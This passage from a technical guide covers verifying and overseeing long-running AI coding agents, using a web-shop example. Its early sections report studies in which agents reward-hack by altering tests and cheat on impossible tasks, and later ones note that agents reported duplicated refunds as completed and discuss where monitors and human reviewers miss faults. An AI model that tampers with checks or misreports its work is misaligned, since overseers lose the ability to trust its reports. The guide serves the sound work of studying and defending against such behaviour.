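| A way to stop and call a person | Many files | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Instructions worked very well in one setting but hardly at all in BAITBENCH, where prompts that stressed valid results cut reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop was more effective for the two OpenAI models but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

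Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. This doesn't mean that the agents became more honest, since an agent can't tailor its work to a test it hasn't seen. With the tests hidden, agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from altering them, though other shortcuts remained. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes to the environment that closed off shortcuts cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing the number of tasks solved.

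If a harness sends an agent back until it passes an increment's check, the repeated attempts can increase cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. On SpecBench, more rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests.

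For the stock slice, the harness could show the agent the six items and keep a second version hidden, with different products and quantities. The hidden version must not require anything that the brief leaves out, or it will reject good work. Somebody also has to renew it periodically, because every failure report reveals something about the hidden test to the agent.

### What each kind of check misses

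Protecting a check keeps an agent from tampering with it, but the check still detects only some faults. Each kind of check in this table could miss a different fault in the stock slice.

| Kind of check | What it does | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs one small piece of code alone | The subtraction is right, but the checkout never uses it |
| Test through the running program | Acts as a customer and reads the result | Two simultaneous orders oversell the mugs, because the test has only one customer |
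| Hidden test | Tests behaviour with examples the agent can't see | Cancelled orders never return to stock, because the test's author forgot them too |
| Comparison with a reference | Gives two versions the same input and compares the results | Both versions miscount returned goods |
| Machine-checked proof | Shows that a stated property holds for every input it covers | Stock never falls below zero, because the shop refuses every order |
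| Second AI model | Reads the code or tries the product | The model misreads the owner's rule the same way the agent did |
| Person | Judges whether the result is what they wanted | A rare timing fault that never appears while the person is looking |

Bun's translators used the old program's tests, and Ladybird's compared the output of two versions. When two versions differ, someone has to find out which is wrong. *Keel* (2026) describes a program of the same name that checks safety certificates inside an operating system's kernel. Its developers fed about 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to a similar checker. They had already proved that Keel accepts only valid steps. If the other checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either the other checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, so the developers read each such step by hand. This testing exposed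 five of the bugs they list in the other checker, two of which no other method had found.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries establish

A test covers the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every input within stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such work used to take experts years. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how Anthropic and its partner Theorem did it:

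1. They took a small test program that each library's developers had already written to feed it arbitrary data.
2. They compiled the test program and the library into a single program, with extra instructions that turn invalid uses of memory into crashes.
3. Software generated the statement to prove, which is roughly that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB.
4. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If a bug made the statement false, Claude repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version.
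5. A separate program, Rocq's proof checker, verified the proof.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but hardly anyone needs to read them because the proof checker doesn't depend on Claude's honesty or skill. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to try. When repairing a program, however, an agent could prevent crashes by removing functionality, so the system penalised repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs they affected, and logged them for audit.

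People do have to read the statement. Lim and colleagues construct an example of a library that opens a file, reads pieces of it and closes it. The library mistakenly limits each read to the total length of the file instead of the length that is left. The developers' test program opens a file, reads once and closes it. A single read never runs past the end, so the proof succeeds. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

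The gap is wide in the real libraries too. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of them and found that the developers' test programs used an average of 22.1% of each library's functions. They built broader test programs that use 89.3% of the functions and call them in any permitted order. They haven't proved the broader statements, which are much harder to prove because the data left by one call affects the next, but running tests with the broader programs has already exposed new bugs.

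Testing in another project exposed bugs outside the part that had been proved correct. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that decompressing its output always returns the original data for inputs under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude ran more than 105 million tests on it. The tests exposed no memory faults in the program's own code, but they did expose one bug in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and another in the underlying software that runs every Lean program.

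The statement being proved can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which gives one side of a public dispute with the company Cryspen, reports that Cryspen's formal description of an encryption standard computed a different function from the standard. Even a program fully proved to match that description would not have implemented the standard correctly.

Other requirements can't be proved at all. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes that nobody can prove an app recognises birds without a formal definition of a bird. TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, also has no direct way to state that a game is winnable, because that is a claim about what could happen, not what always happens. The owner of the web shop could ask for a proof that stock never falls below zero and that every order for available goods succeeds, but a person would have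 to judge whether customers understand the page.

### Second models and people as checkers

A second model can apply criteria that nobody has turned into a test, but it is less reliable on more complicated work. When Zhong and colleagues asked models to spot cheating in recorded agent runs, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on single-function tasks and 42% to 65% on tasks with many files.

Elaborate review procedures may not be necessary. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. In a logic bug, a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, usually without crashing.

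An unreliable checker can still help choose between several attempts. Rahman and colleagues used their trained model, Scout, to pick the most promising of an agent's runs on each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

Human reviewers notice faults that good tests miss. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them who had written each one. The changes attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests people had already screened for fairness. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

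Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic tests. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with the changes.

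These changes were small, and the original human fixes averaged about 17 lines. In the web shop, a maintainer might find that the stock slice passes all six items but calculates the basket total in a second place, which the next agent will fail to update. Once a person has noticed the duplicate calculation, a program can enforce a rule against it in every later check.

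## What to do when a check passes or fails

When a reliable check passes, the agent should start the next increment from a working product. When the check fails, the agent has to choose a response that fits the cause, or it may keep repeating the same fault for the rest of the run.

### The working loop

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, describe a loop that Anthropic has used to build applications. An agent first turns the request into a list of features, all marked as not yet passing, and later sessions complete them one at a time. With a rerun of all earlier checks added, the loop has eight actions:

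1. Confirm that the current state works. The agent reads the progress record, starts the shop and places a test order. Without this, it could build on a broken shop and later look for the fault in the wrong increment.
2. Take one increment. An agent that starts several may run out of context with all of them half written.
3. Build it, without permission to change its check. Anthropic recommends blocking edits to test files while an agent fixes code, so that it can't get a pass by weakening the test.
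4. Run the acceptance check on a fresh copy of the shop. This keeps the agent from stopping when the work merely looks finished.
5. Rerun the earlier checks, to catch any old feature that the new work has broken.
6. Save a version that the harness can restore, so that a later failure doesn't cost the agent its finished work.
7. Record the work and mark the increment as passing. Otherwise the next session may repeat a failed approach or mistake an unfinished feature for a finished one.
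8. Hand over to a new session, which starts from the record instead of a long history that includes old mistakes.

A saved version must include everything the increment changed. Git, a program that stores successive versions of code, doesn't normally store the contents of a database. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent's built-in checkpoints don't record changes made by shell commands or other programs. For the web shop, the harness would need to save a copy of the test database with each version of the code.

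Prabaker and Wilson say the record should have two parts. One is a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which faults the evaluator found and whether each fix worked. The other is an up-to-date description of the code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a further safeguard, a log of every event, stored outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

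Newer models may not need a fresh session for every increment. Prabaker and Wilson report that their team stopped resetting sessions when using Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed coherent through a continuous two-hour build.

### When agents check without a schedule

Agents tend to check their work late unless the harness requires it earlier. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) audited 193 runs from three models and three harnesses on 45 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted what the agents wrote and did at each step into categories such as planning, acting and verifying.

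Verification took up at most 14% of the agents' output. It was almost absent early in the runs and peaked at the end. The pass rate was 36% for the third of runs with the least verification and 74% for the third with the most. Every successful run included some verification.

Verification may not have caused the whole difference. An agent that gets stuck may never get far enough to verify its work, and stronger models may both verify more and solve more tasks. The audit also didn't compare these runs with runs in which a harness scheduled checks along the way.

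The audit gives some support for handing work over to a new session with a short record. As the runs went on, the number of previous steps in an agent's context grew from about 5 to about 30, but the number it needed for its current step grew only from 1.4 to 3.0. Handovers can lose information, though. When Shen and colleagues gave the same tasks to teams of agents with separate contexts, the agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. Agents also made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps after receiving a subtask as they did later. A record that lists failed attempts and the commands for starting the program should reduce both problems.

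### Four responses to a failed check

When a check fails, somebody first has to determine whether the check itself is correct. If the check contradicts the brief, the agent should stop and tell a person. If the check is correct, there are four ways to respond.

| Response | What the agent does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the same action | The cause was temporary, such as a test browser that failed to start |
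| Repair | Keeps the work and changes the faulty part | The evidence points to a particular fault and the rest of the increment is sound |
| Restore | Returns to a saved version and builds again from there | The agent has damaged code or data, or its repairs keep causing new failures |
| Revise the plan | Changes the increment, the order of work or a shared decision | An agent that followed the plan perfectly would still fail |

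Retrying or restoring won't help if the agent would make the same mistake again when it started over with the same instructions.

Chen and colleagues tested this in OrchestraBench. They put five kinds of fault into a chain of arithmetic stages and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through it 30 times for each kind. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan approval.

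| Fault | Correct final answers, arithmetic | Correct final answers, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| False value in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting results from other agents | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

A failed tool produces an obvious error, but the last three faults are hidden, and the agent never recovered from them. Retrying reproduced these faults because their cause was still in the prompt. It also delayed their detection. Two other Claude models showed almost the same pattern on the arithmetic version.

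Chen and colleagues also gave the model a trusted value from before the fault and permission to correct anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures, compared with only 8% when it had the same permission but no trusted value. The task was a short chain of sums with no acceptance checks between stages, but this suggests that increments could help with repairs by giving the agent results that have passed a sound check to compare with later ones.

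Restoring an earlier state also fails if the cause of the fault remains. For each of the 95 failed multi-agent runs described earlier, Wang and colleagues had Claude judge whether returning the agent to its own state just before the fault would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed it again. In the other four, the error had spread into shared state, which restoring one agent would not correct. Claude made these judgements from the records, and nobody reran the tasks with a restore.

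In 34 of the 95 runs, the agent or its harness responded to trouble, usually by making a new plan or retrying, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief that had caused the trouble.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how much recovery matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if agents never recover, compared with about 60% if an agent with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

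Restoring can work well when the agent also learns from the failed attempt. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that restores both the agent's context and its files to a checkpoint the agent chooses, and adds a note on what went wrong. They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of acceptance criteria. After each submission, the agent was told only the first criterion it had failed.

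They compared rewinding with continuing from the current state, restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, and continuing while another model reviewed every action in advance. Agents that rewound solved the most tasks with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that only continued stopped making progress soonest, and solved 62.2% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because an agent that returns to a point before its bad plan, with a note explaining why the plan failed, can make a different plan. The experiment compared responses to failure and didn't vary how the job was divided.

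The harness also needs a limit on repairs, partly because repeated attempts give an agent more chances to cheat. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends starting a fresh session after two failed corrections of the same problem, with a better prompt that includes what the person has learned. The guide gives no trial data for the limit of two.

### A failed check in the web shop

Suppose the agent has finished customer accounts, product search, stock levels and discount codes, and is now building delivery options. The acceptance check for delivery options uses a customer, Ana, whose account has an address in Lisbon.

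1. Ana orders two mugs at €24.50 each and sends them to a friend in Porto by express delivery for €6.00. The page shows a total of €55.00.
2. The order record holds the Porto address and the delivery charge.
3. Ana's account page still shows the Lisbon address.
4. The tests for earlier features still pass.

The agent builds the feature, and item 3 fails because Ana's account now shows Porto. The harness reruns the check on a fresh copy of the shop and gets the same result, so the cause isn't a temporary glitch.

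The agent tries a repair that puts the customer's old address back after each order. Item 3 now passes, but item 2 fails because the order record shows Lisbon. The agent then moves the line that restores the address, and item 3 fails again.

After two failed repairs, the harness starts a new session to find the cause. The agent compares the database before and after Ana's order and finds that an order doesn't store an address. It only points to the customer's account, which can hold one address. This is the one-address design from the 40-cell example. The agent chose it in the first increment, and the accounts check couldn't expose it.

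If the harness restored the version from before the agent started on delivery options and changed nothing else, the agent would run into the same obstacle. Going back to before the first increment would discard four working features, and an agent with the same plan might well design the account the same way again.

So the harness restores the version saved after the discount code increment, which removes the failed repairs, and the agent proposes a new increment to complete before delivery options. The new increment lets customers save several addresses and gives each order its own copy of the address it was sent to. Its check passes only if every existing customer still has their address and every old order shows one. The change also affects refunds and order history, so it goes to a person, who approves it and adds a rule about order addresses to the file of shared decisions.

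The agent completes the new increment and then builds delivery options, which pass their original check. But if a customer moved house before the change, the shop still has no record of where it sent that customer's older orders. The agent can copy the customer's current address into those orders, but it should mark that address as uncertain.

### Actions that need a check beforehand

Restoring the shop's code and database doesn't reverse payments or recall emails that the shop has already sent. The agent can avoid most irreversible actions during development by using test services. But if a job includes moving real orders, emailing customers or issuing refunds, an acceptance check at the end of the increment comes too late to prevent harm.

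Even a simple retry can be dangerous. Suppose the shop owes a customer €22.05 for one of two discounted mugs. The agent sends the refund request, but the connection times out. It looks up the customer's refunds, finds none and sends the request again. The first request was only delayed, so both go through and the customer receives €44.10.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions, using 25,930 episodes with simulated services for payments, email, social media posts and software releases. The instructions normally told the agent to perform every action exactly once. When only the confirmation had gone missing and the agent could look up what had happened, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%.

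More careful checking can't fully solve this. An agent that never resends a request will leave the job undone whenever the first one is lost. If it resends after a wait, it will still produce a duplicate when the first request is delayed for longer than that, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. The agent would need to know the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

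The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so repeating a refund with the same key has no further effect. When Li made every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it before the second.

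Keys only work where the service supports them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 business workflows in which the confirmation of an action went missing. Simple retries duplicated the action in 53% of runs. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. Those three produced no duplicates. In further tests, where the connection failed partway through a multi-part change, neither retries nor separate keys for each request worked reliably.

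The harness should check some actions, such as refunds and deletions, before they happen. For a refund, a program can confirm that the amount is no more than the customer is still owed, that no earlier request is unresolved, and that the service accepts idempotency keys, which let it recognize a repeated request. The harness should create the key itself and store it outside anything it might later restore. Wang and colleagues warn that a model writes each request afresh, so a restored agent may send a slightly different request that the service treats as new. For a deletion, the program can confirm that a backup exists and that somebody has successfully restored from it.

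An agent can often delay sending messages until the increment passes its check. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that holds outgoing actions in a queue until the whole set passes validation. The shop could hold its customer emails this way, and a person could read a sample before they go out.

Applying such checks to every action would be a mistake. According to Anthropic's guide, people are just clicking through by about the tenth approval. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 solved markedly fewer tasks when another model reviewed every action than without review, though the experiment didn't measure how much harm the reviews prevented. Ordinary edits to a copy of the shop don't need review until the acceptance check, because the harness can undo them.

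The acceptance check should still look for duplicates by comparing the refunds in the payment company's records with those the shop intended to make. In 90% of the episodes where Li's agents duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed.

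## What the human overseer reviews

A program can run acceptance checks as often as needed, but a person can read only so much code in a day. Dividing the task into increments gives the overseer more pieces to read, each of them smaller. This helps if people find more faults when they review code in small pieces, and if the extra interruptions don't use up the time they need for reading.

### The reading load

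Suppose the ten features of the web shop take 4,000 lines of code. The overseer could read them as one change at the end or as twenty changes of 200 lines, two for each feature. At 400 lines an hour, the reading takes ten hours either way. But at the start of each sitting, the overseer has to recall how the shop works and what the change is for. If this takes ten minutes each time, reviewing the twenty changes in separate sittings adds 3 hours 20 minutes.

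The single change also has this overhead, because few people can read code attentively for ten hours without stopping. If the reviewer stops after every hour of reading, the change takes ten sittings, which add 1 hour 40 minutes to the review.

| Reading speed | Time to regain context | One change of 4,000 lines | Twenty changes of 200 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour | 10 minutes | 11 h 40 min | 13 h 20 min |
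| 400 lines an hour | 30 minutes | 15 h | 20 h |
| 200 lines an hour | 10 minutes | 23 h 20 min | 23 h 20 min |
| 200 lines an hour | 30 minutes | 30 h | 30 h |

Dividing the work adds nothing at the slower speed, because each small change fills one sitting, but it adds 14% or 33% at the faster speed. A reviewer who needs half an hour each time should therefore get larger increments.

The table leaves out drawbacks of both approaches. With increments, the reviewer may read some code twice because later features change earlier ones. If the agent rewrites a tenth of the lines, rereading them adds an hour at the faster speed. The agent also has to wait for twenty approvals or continue without them. With the single change, the reviewer has more to remember at every sitting and may find a fault in code that thousands of later lines depend on.

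### How size and speed affect what reviewers find

The best-known limits on code review come from AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at a pace no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear, the company behind the study, sold the software used for the reviews.

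The study measured how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so the lower figures for large changes could mean that reviewers missed more or that those changes had fewer defects per line. The article also recommends stopping after an hour, but it derives this limit from the other two. SmartBear now advertises that the number of defects reviewers find per line is almost zero above 400 lines.

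*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* gives better evidence, from a controlled experiment. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli planted defects in three changes to a text editor and had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review them.

| Lines in the change | Average time | Approximate lines per hour | Average number of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
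| 31 | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 1.76 of 3 (59%) |
| 233 | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 3.5 of 10 (35%) |
| 490 | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 3.16 of 9 (35%) |

The changes contained different defects, and much of the longest one was code that had only been moved. For a fairer comparison, the researchers planted one kind of mistake, two arguments in the wrong order, in the smallest change and one of the larger ones. In the smallest change, 38 of the 50 reviewers caught it. The larger change contained two such mistakes; 19 reviewers caught one and 16 caught the other.

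Everyone reviewed the smallest change first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The researchers varied the order of the two large changes, and reviewers spent 31% less time on the second than on the first and found 19% fewer defects. Even so, the results give no reason to treat 200 lines as safe, since reviewers missed most of the defects in a change only slightly longer.

Reading speed also matters. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that when developers reviewed their own work, their speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after allowing for ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, they found more than half of the defects. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation where developers read their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the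 defects, while colleagues read at just over 200 and found 68%. The colleagues were also new to the code, so speed may not explain the whole gap.

None of these studies gave some reviewers a piece of work whole and others the same work in parts, but *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a trial that did. The 28 participants, who were developers and students, reviewed a change of about 100 lines that mixed a new feature with a reorganisation of old code. Half received it as one pull request (a proposed change that somebody can review before it joins the main program) and half as two. Both versions contained the same three defects.

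The group with two pull requests found 17 defects in total and the other group found 20, which is not a significant difference. Both groups took about the same time, but the first group raised one false alarm and the other raised six. The whole change was small, so the trial tested the effect of separating unrelated work more than the effect of size. Its 28 participants were also too few to rule out a moderate effect on defect detection.

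Data from real projects suggest that a change can also be too small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files, and counted how often a later bug fix involved one of those files. The rate was lowest for pull requests of about ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. However, later fixes involved more than half of the files, so this measure can't distinguish well between a fault that reviewers missed and a file that changes often.

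### Slices and layers from the reviewer's side

These studies compare changes of different sizes and don't compare end-to-end slices with layers, but two of their findings are relevant to that choice. The swapped arguments in the experiment by Baum and colleagues are hard to notice without seeing both the function and the code that calls it. With an end-to-end slice, the reviewer sees the rule that calculates a discount together with the checkout that uses it, whereas a layer-by-layer plan puts them in separate reviews, with all the other features in between.

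The other finding favours dividing work by layer. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, and found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change affected more directories. The number of directories predicted missed defects better than any other factor in the study. Programmers often keep each layer in its own directory, so a slice through four layers may touch more directories than a change of the same length within one layer. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

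### What happened when the number of changes doubled

Small changes help only if someone still reads them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical head had set a target of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

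| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request stayed far below 200 lines, yet people commented on a smaller share of pull requests. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures don't show how many people had stopped reading. But approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which also fits the warning in Anthropic's guide that people soon start clicking through permission requests.

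Other companies show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted work and 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

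He and colleagues studied pull requests at one company. When people there reviewed AI-written pull requests, the time from the first human review to the merge was about 20% longer, and reviewers wrote about 9% more comments, than for other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The company accepted both kinds at the same rate. These comparisons adjust for the size of the pull request, so they don't show whether smaller AI-written changes are more likely to be accepted or contain fewer faults.

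### Whether reverts measure missed faults

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. That share might have risen if reviewers had started letting many more serious faults through. The number of reverts per developer still grew by about 40%, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

The count of reverts also leaves out many faults. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. If the web shop's owner discovers that the discount column holds only whole euros, an agent will probably change the column's type, because the owner won't want to remove discount codes altogether. That fault is then never counted, and neither is a security hole that nobody has found.

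Counting pull requests that fix bugs might capture more of these faults. Those grew 2.6-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The researchers had no records of the reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new AI-written ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a weaker claim than saying reviewers caught as many faults as before. Growth in automated review may also have made up for some of the lost human attention.

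### Decisions that need a person

An overseer who can't read everything needs to know which of the agent's decisions to verify. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench around three kinds of decision in software work:

- The requirements leave something open, and the agent settles it. For example, the rule for scoring unanswered questions can reverse a ranking of AI models.
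- The code departs from the requirements but still passes the existing tests. A program that should count only exact matches might also count answers with a similar meaning.
- The agent makes a choice along the way that the user would want to confirm, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up after a session.

For the first kind, the researchers deleted conditions from the written requirements of 100 tasks. For the second, they changed five behaviours in each of 100 programs and confirmed that the existing tests still passed. The third came from 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to what the agent did. The researchers hid the objection and asked AI models to identify the decision behind it.

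Eight models attempted the tasks with the original material and again with "evidence views". A program that uses no AI model assembles these views. For code, it links each condition to the operation it triggers and the result. For a run, it links each request to the agent's actions and its reply. It then groups related items and keeps a reference to the source of each one. The table shows the models' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

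| Kind of decision | Identifying or explaining it | Locating the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Left open by the requirements | 0.35, or 0.40 with views | 0.39, or 0.48 with views |
| Departs from the requirements | 0.41, or 0.44 with views | 0.41, or 0.56 with views |
| User later objected | 0.42, or 0.47 with views | 0.51, or 0.56 with views |

The views helped the models more with finding evidence than with interpreting it. Even with the views, the models missed too much for an overseer to rely on their list of decisions. Similarly, automated judges often fail to find the first mistake in a run.

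The models did worse when records were long. Without the views, three of the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but only 42% in the longest third, where the records were about nine times as long. The views raised the 42% figure by 11 points. Longer sessions may also be more complicated, which could explain part of the gap, but the result is some reason to have a monitor examine each increment as it finishes.

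Sun and colleagues also added the views to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a test of the connection to an outside service had passed using saved responses. Codex reported that nobody had tested the live connection only when it had the added review. The five cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it works. The benchmark used AI models as monitors, so it doesn't show whether the views help people make better decisions.

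### What to put in front of the reviewer

For each increment, the harness can prepare a page that starts with what a person has to judge. The page for refunds in the web shop might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A customer who returns part of an order gets back what they paid for those goods |
| Check and result | All seven items passed on a fresh copy, but the payment company's test service was unavailable, so one further item did not run |
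| Decisions the agent made unasked | The shop refunds the delivery charge only if the whole order comes back |
| Effects that nobody can undo | After release, this code sends money to customers |
| Where to read first | The 40 lines that calculate the refund |

The reviewer can see at once that the increment hasn't met its acceptance check and that the owner must decide about delivery charges, neither of which would be obvious from 400 lines of code.

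The order and number of files also affect the review. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and Rahman, Codabux and Roy cite an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. In their own data, each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file received any comment by 8.7%, so going from ten files to twenty would cut those odds by about 60%. The harness should put the riskiest code first and keep unrelated changes out of the increment.

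The reviewer should look at the code before reading the agent's explanation of it. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found very few defects in that code. AgileConnection's article considers two possible reasons: writing the notes led authors to find their own mistakes, or the notes led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first. The second is a greater concern with agents, because an agent can write a convincing explanation of code that contains a fault it hasn't noticed.

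### Which increments to read

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A rule for the web shop could sort increments by the harm a fault would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much the automated checks cover.

| What the person does | Increments |
|---|---|
| Reads in full | Those that move money, delete data or control access; those that alter a shared decision, a contract or an acceptance check; those whose requirement no program can test |
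| Reads a random sample | Ordinary features that passed a strong check and that the agent can still change cheaply |
| Leaves to automated checks | Reversible changes with a reliable reference for the right result, such as a reorganisation of well-tested code |

The person also reads the list of decisions the agent made unasked for every increment. Suppose five of the twenty increments need a full reading, ten are ordinary, and five can go through on automated checks alone. If the person samples two of the ordinary ones, they read seven increments, or 1,400 lines. At 400 lines an hour, plus ten minutes per increment to regain context, this takes 4 hours 40 minutes, compared with 13 hours 20 minutes for reading all twenty. Reading the lists takes additional time.

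Reading only a sample of the increments can easily miss faults. If two of the ten ordinary increments are faulty, a sample of two has only a 38% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who notices 60% of the faults they read would find at least one about 23% of the time. Sampling can show over many jobs whether the automated checks are good enough, but it is a poor way to catch a particular fault. When a sample does reveal a serious fault, the reviewer should read the other increments that relied on the same kind of check.

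The rule also depends on sorting the increments correctly. An agent shouldn't sort its own work, but a program can send anything that touches payments or the database design to a person. The program would still miss an ordinary-looking change with wide effects. A reviewer who reads an increment in full may still not recognise a problem. The design that gave each customer only one address would have gone to a person under this rule, but it might have looked reasonable until delivery options needed a second address.

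People also lose familiarity with code they never read, which makes their later reviews slower and less reliable. They can limit this by rotating which ordinary increments they read.

No trial has tested this rule, but a team can measure how well its own reviewers perform by adapting the method behind AgentMonBench. Someone changes one behaviour in a copy of an increment so that the tests still pass, records whether the reviewer notices the change, and then discards the copy. If reviewers rarely notice, adding approvals won't help until each review gets more time or better evidence.

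## Faults that appear only when the parts are combined

Even after an agent has finished all ten features of the web shop and each has passed its acceptance check, the shop can still fail when customers use it.

The slice that handles discount codes stores one discount for the whole order. When Ana buys two mugs at €24.50 each with the code SPRING10, the order record holds a discount of €4.90. The refund logic treats that figure as the discount on each item, so if Ana returns one mug, she gets back €19.60 instead of €22.05. The refund check passed because its test order contained a single mug, so the discount on the order and the discount on the item were the same.

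The wish list slice puts a heart icon beside every product and runs a separate database query for each. At 5 milliseconds per query, this adds 25 milliseconds to a page in a test shop with five products, but one second to a real page with 200.

The owner has also promised that closing an account erases the customer's personal details, but nobody assigned this promise to a slice. Closing an account removes the customer's record but leaves their address on each order and their name on each review.

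| Kind of fault | Example in the shop | Why the slices' own checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface mismatch | Refunds misread the stored discount | Each check uses data on which both readings agree |
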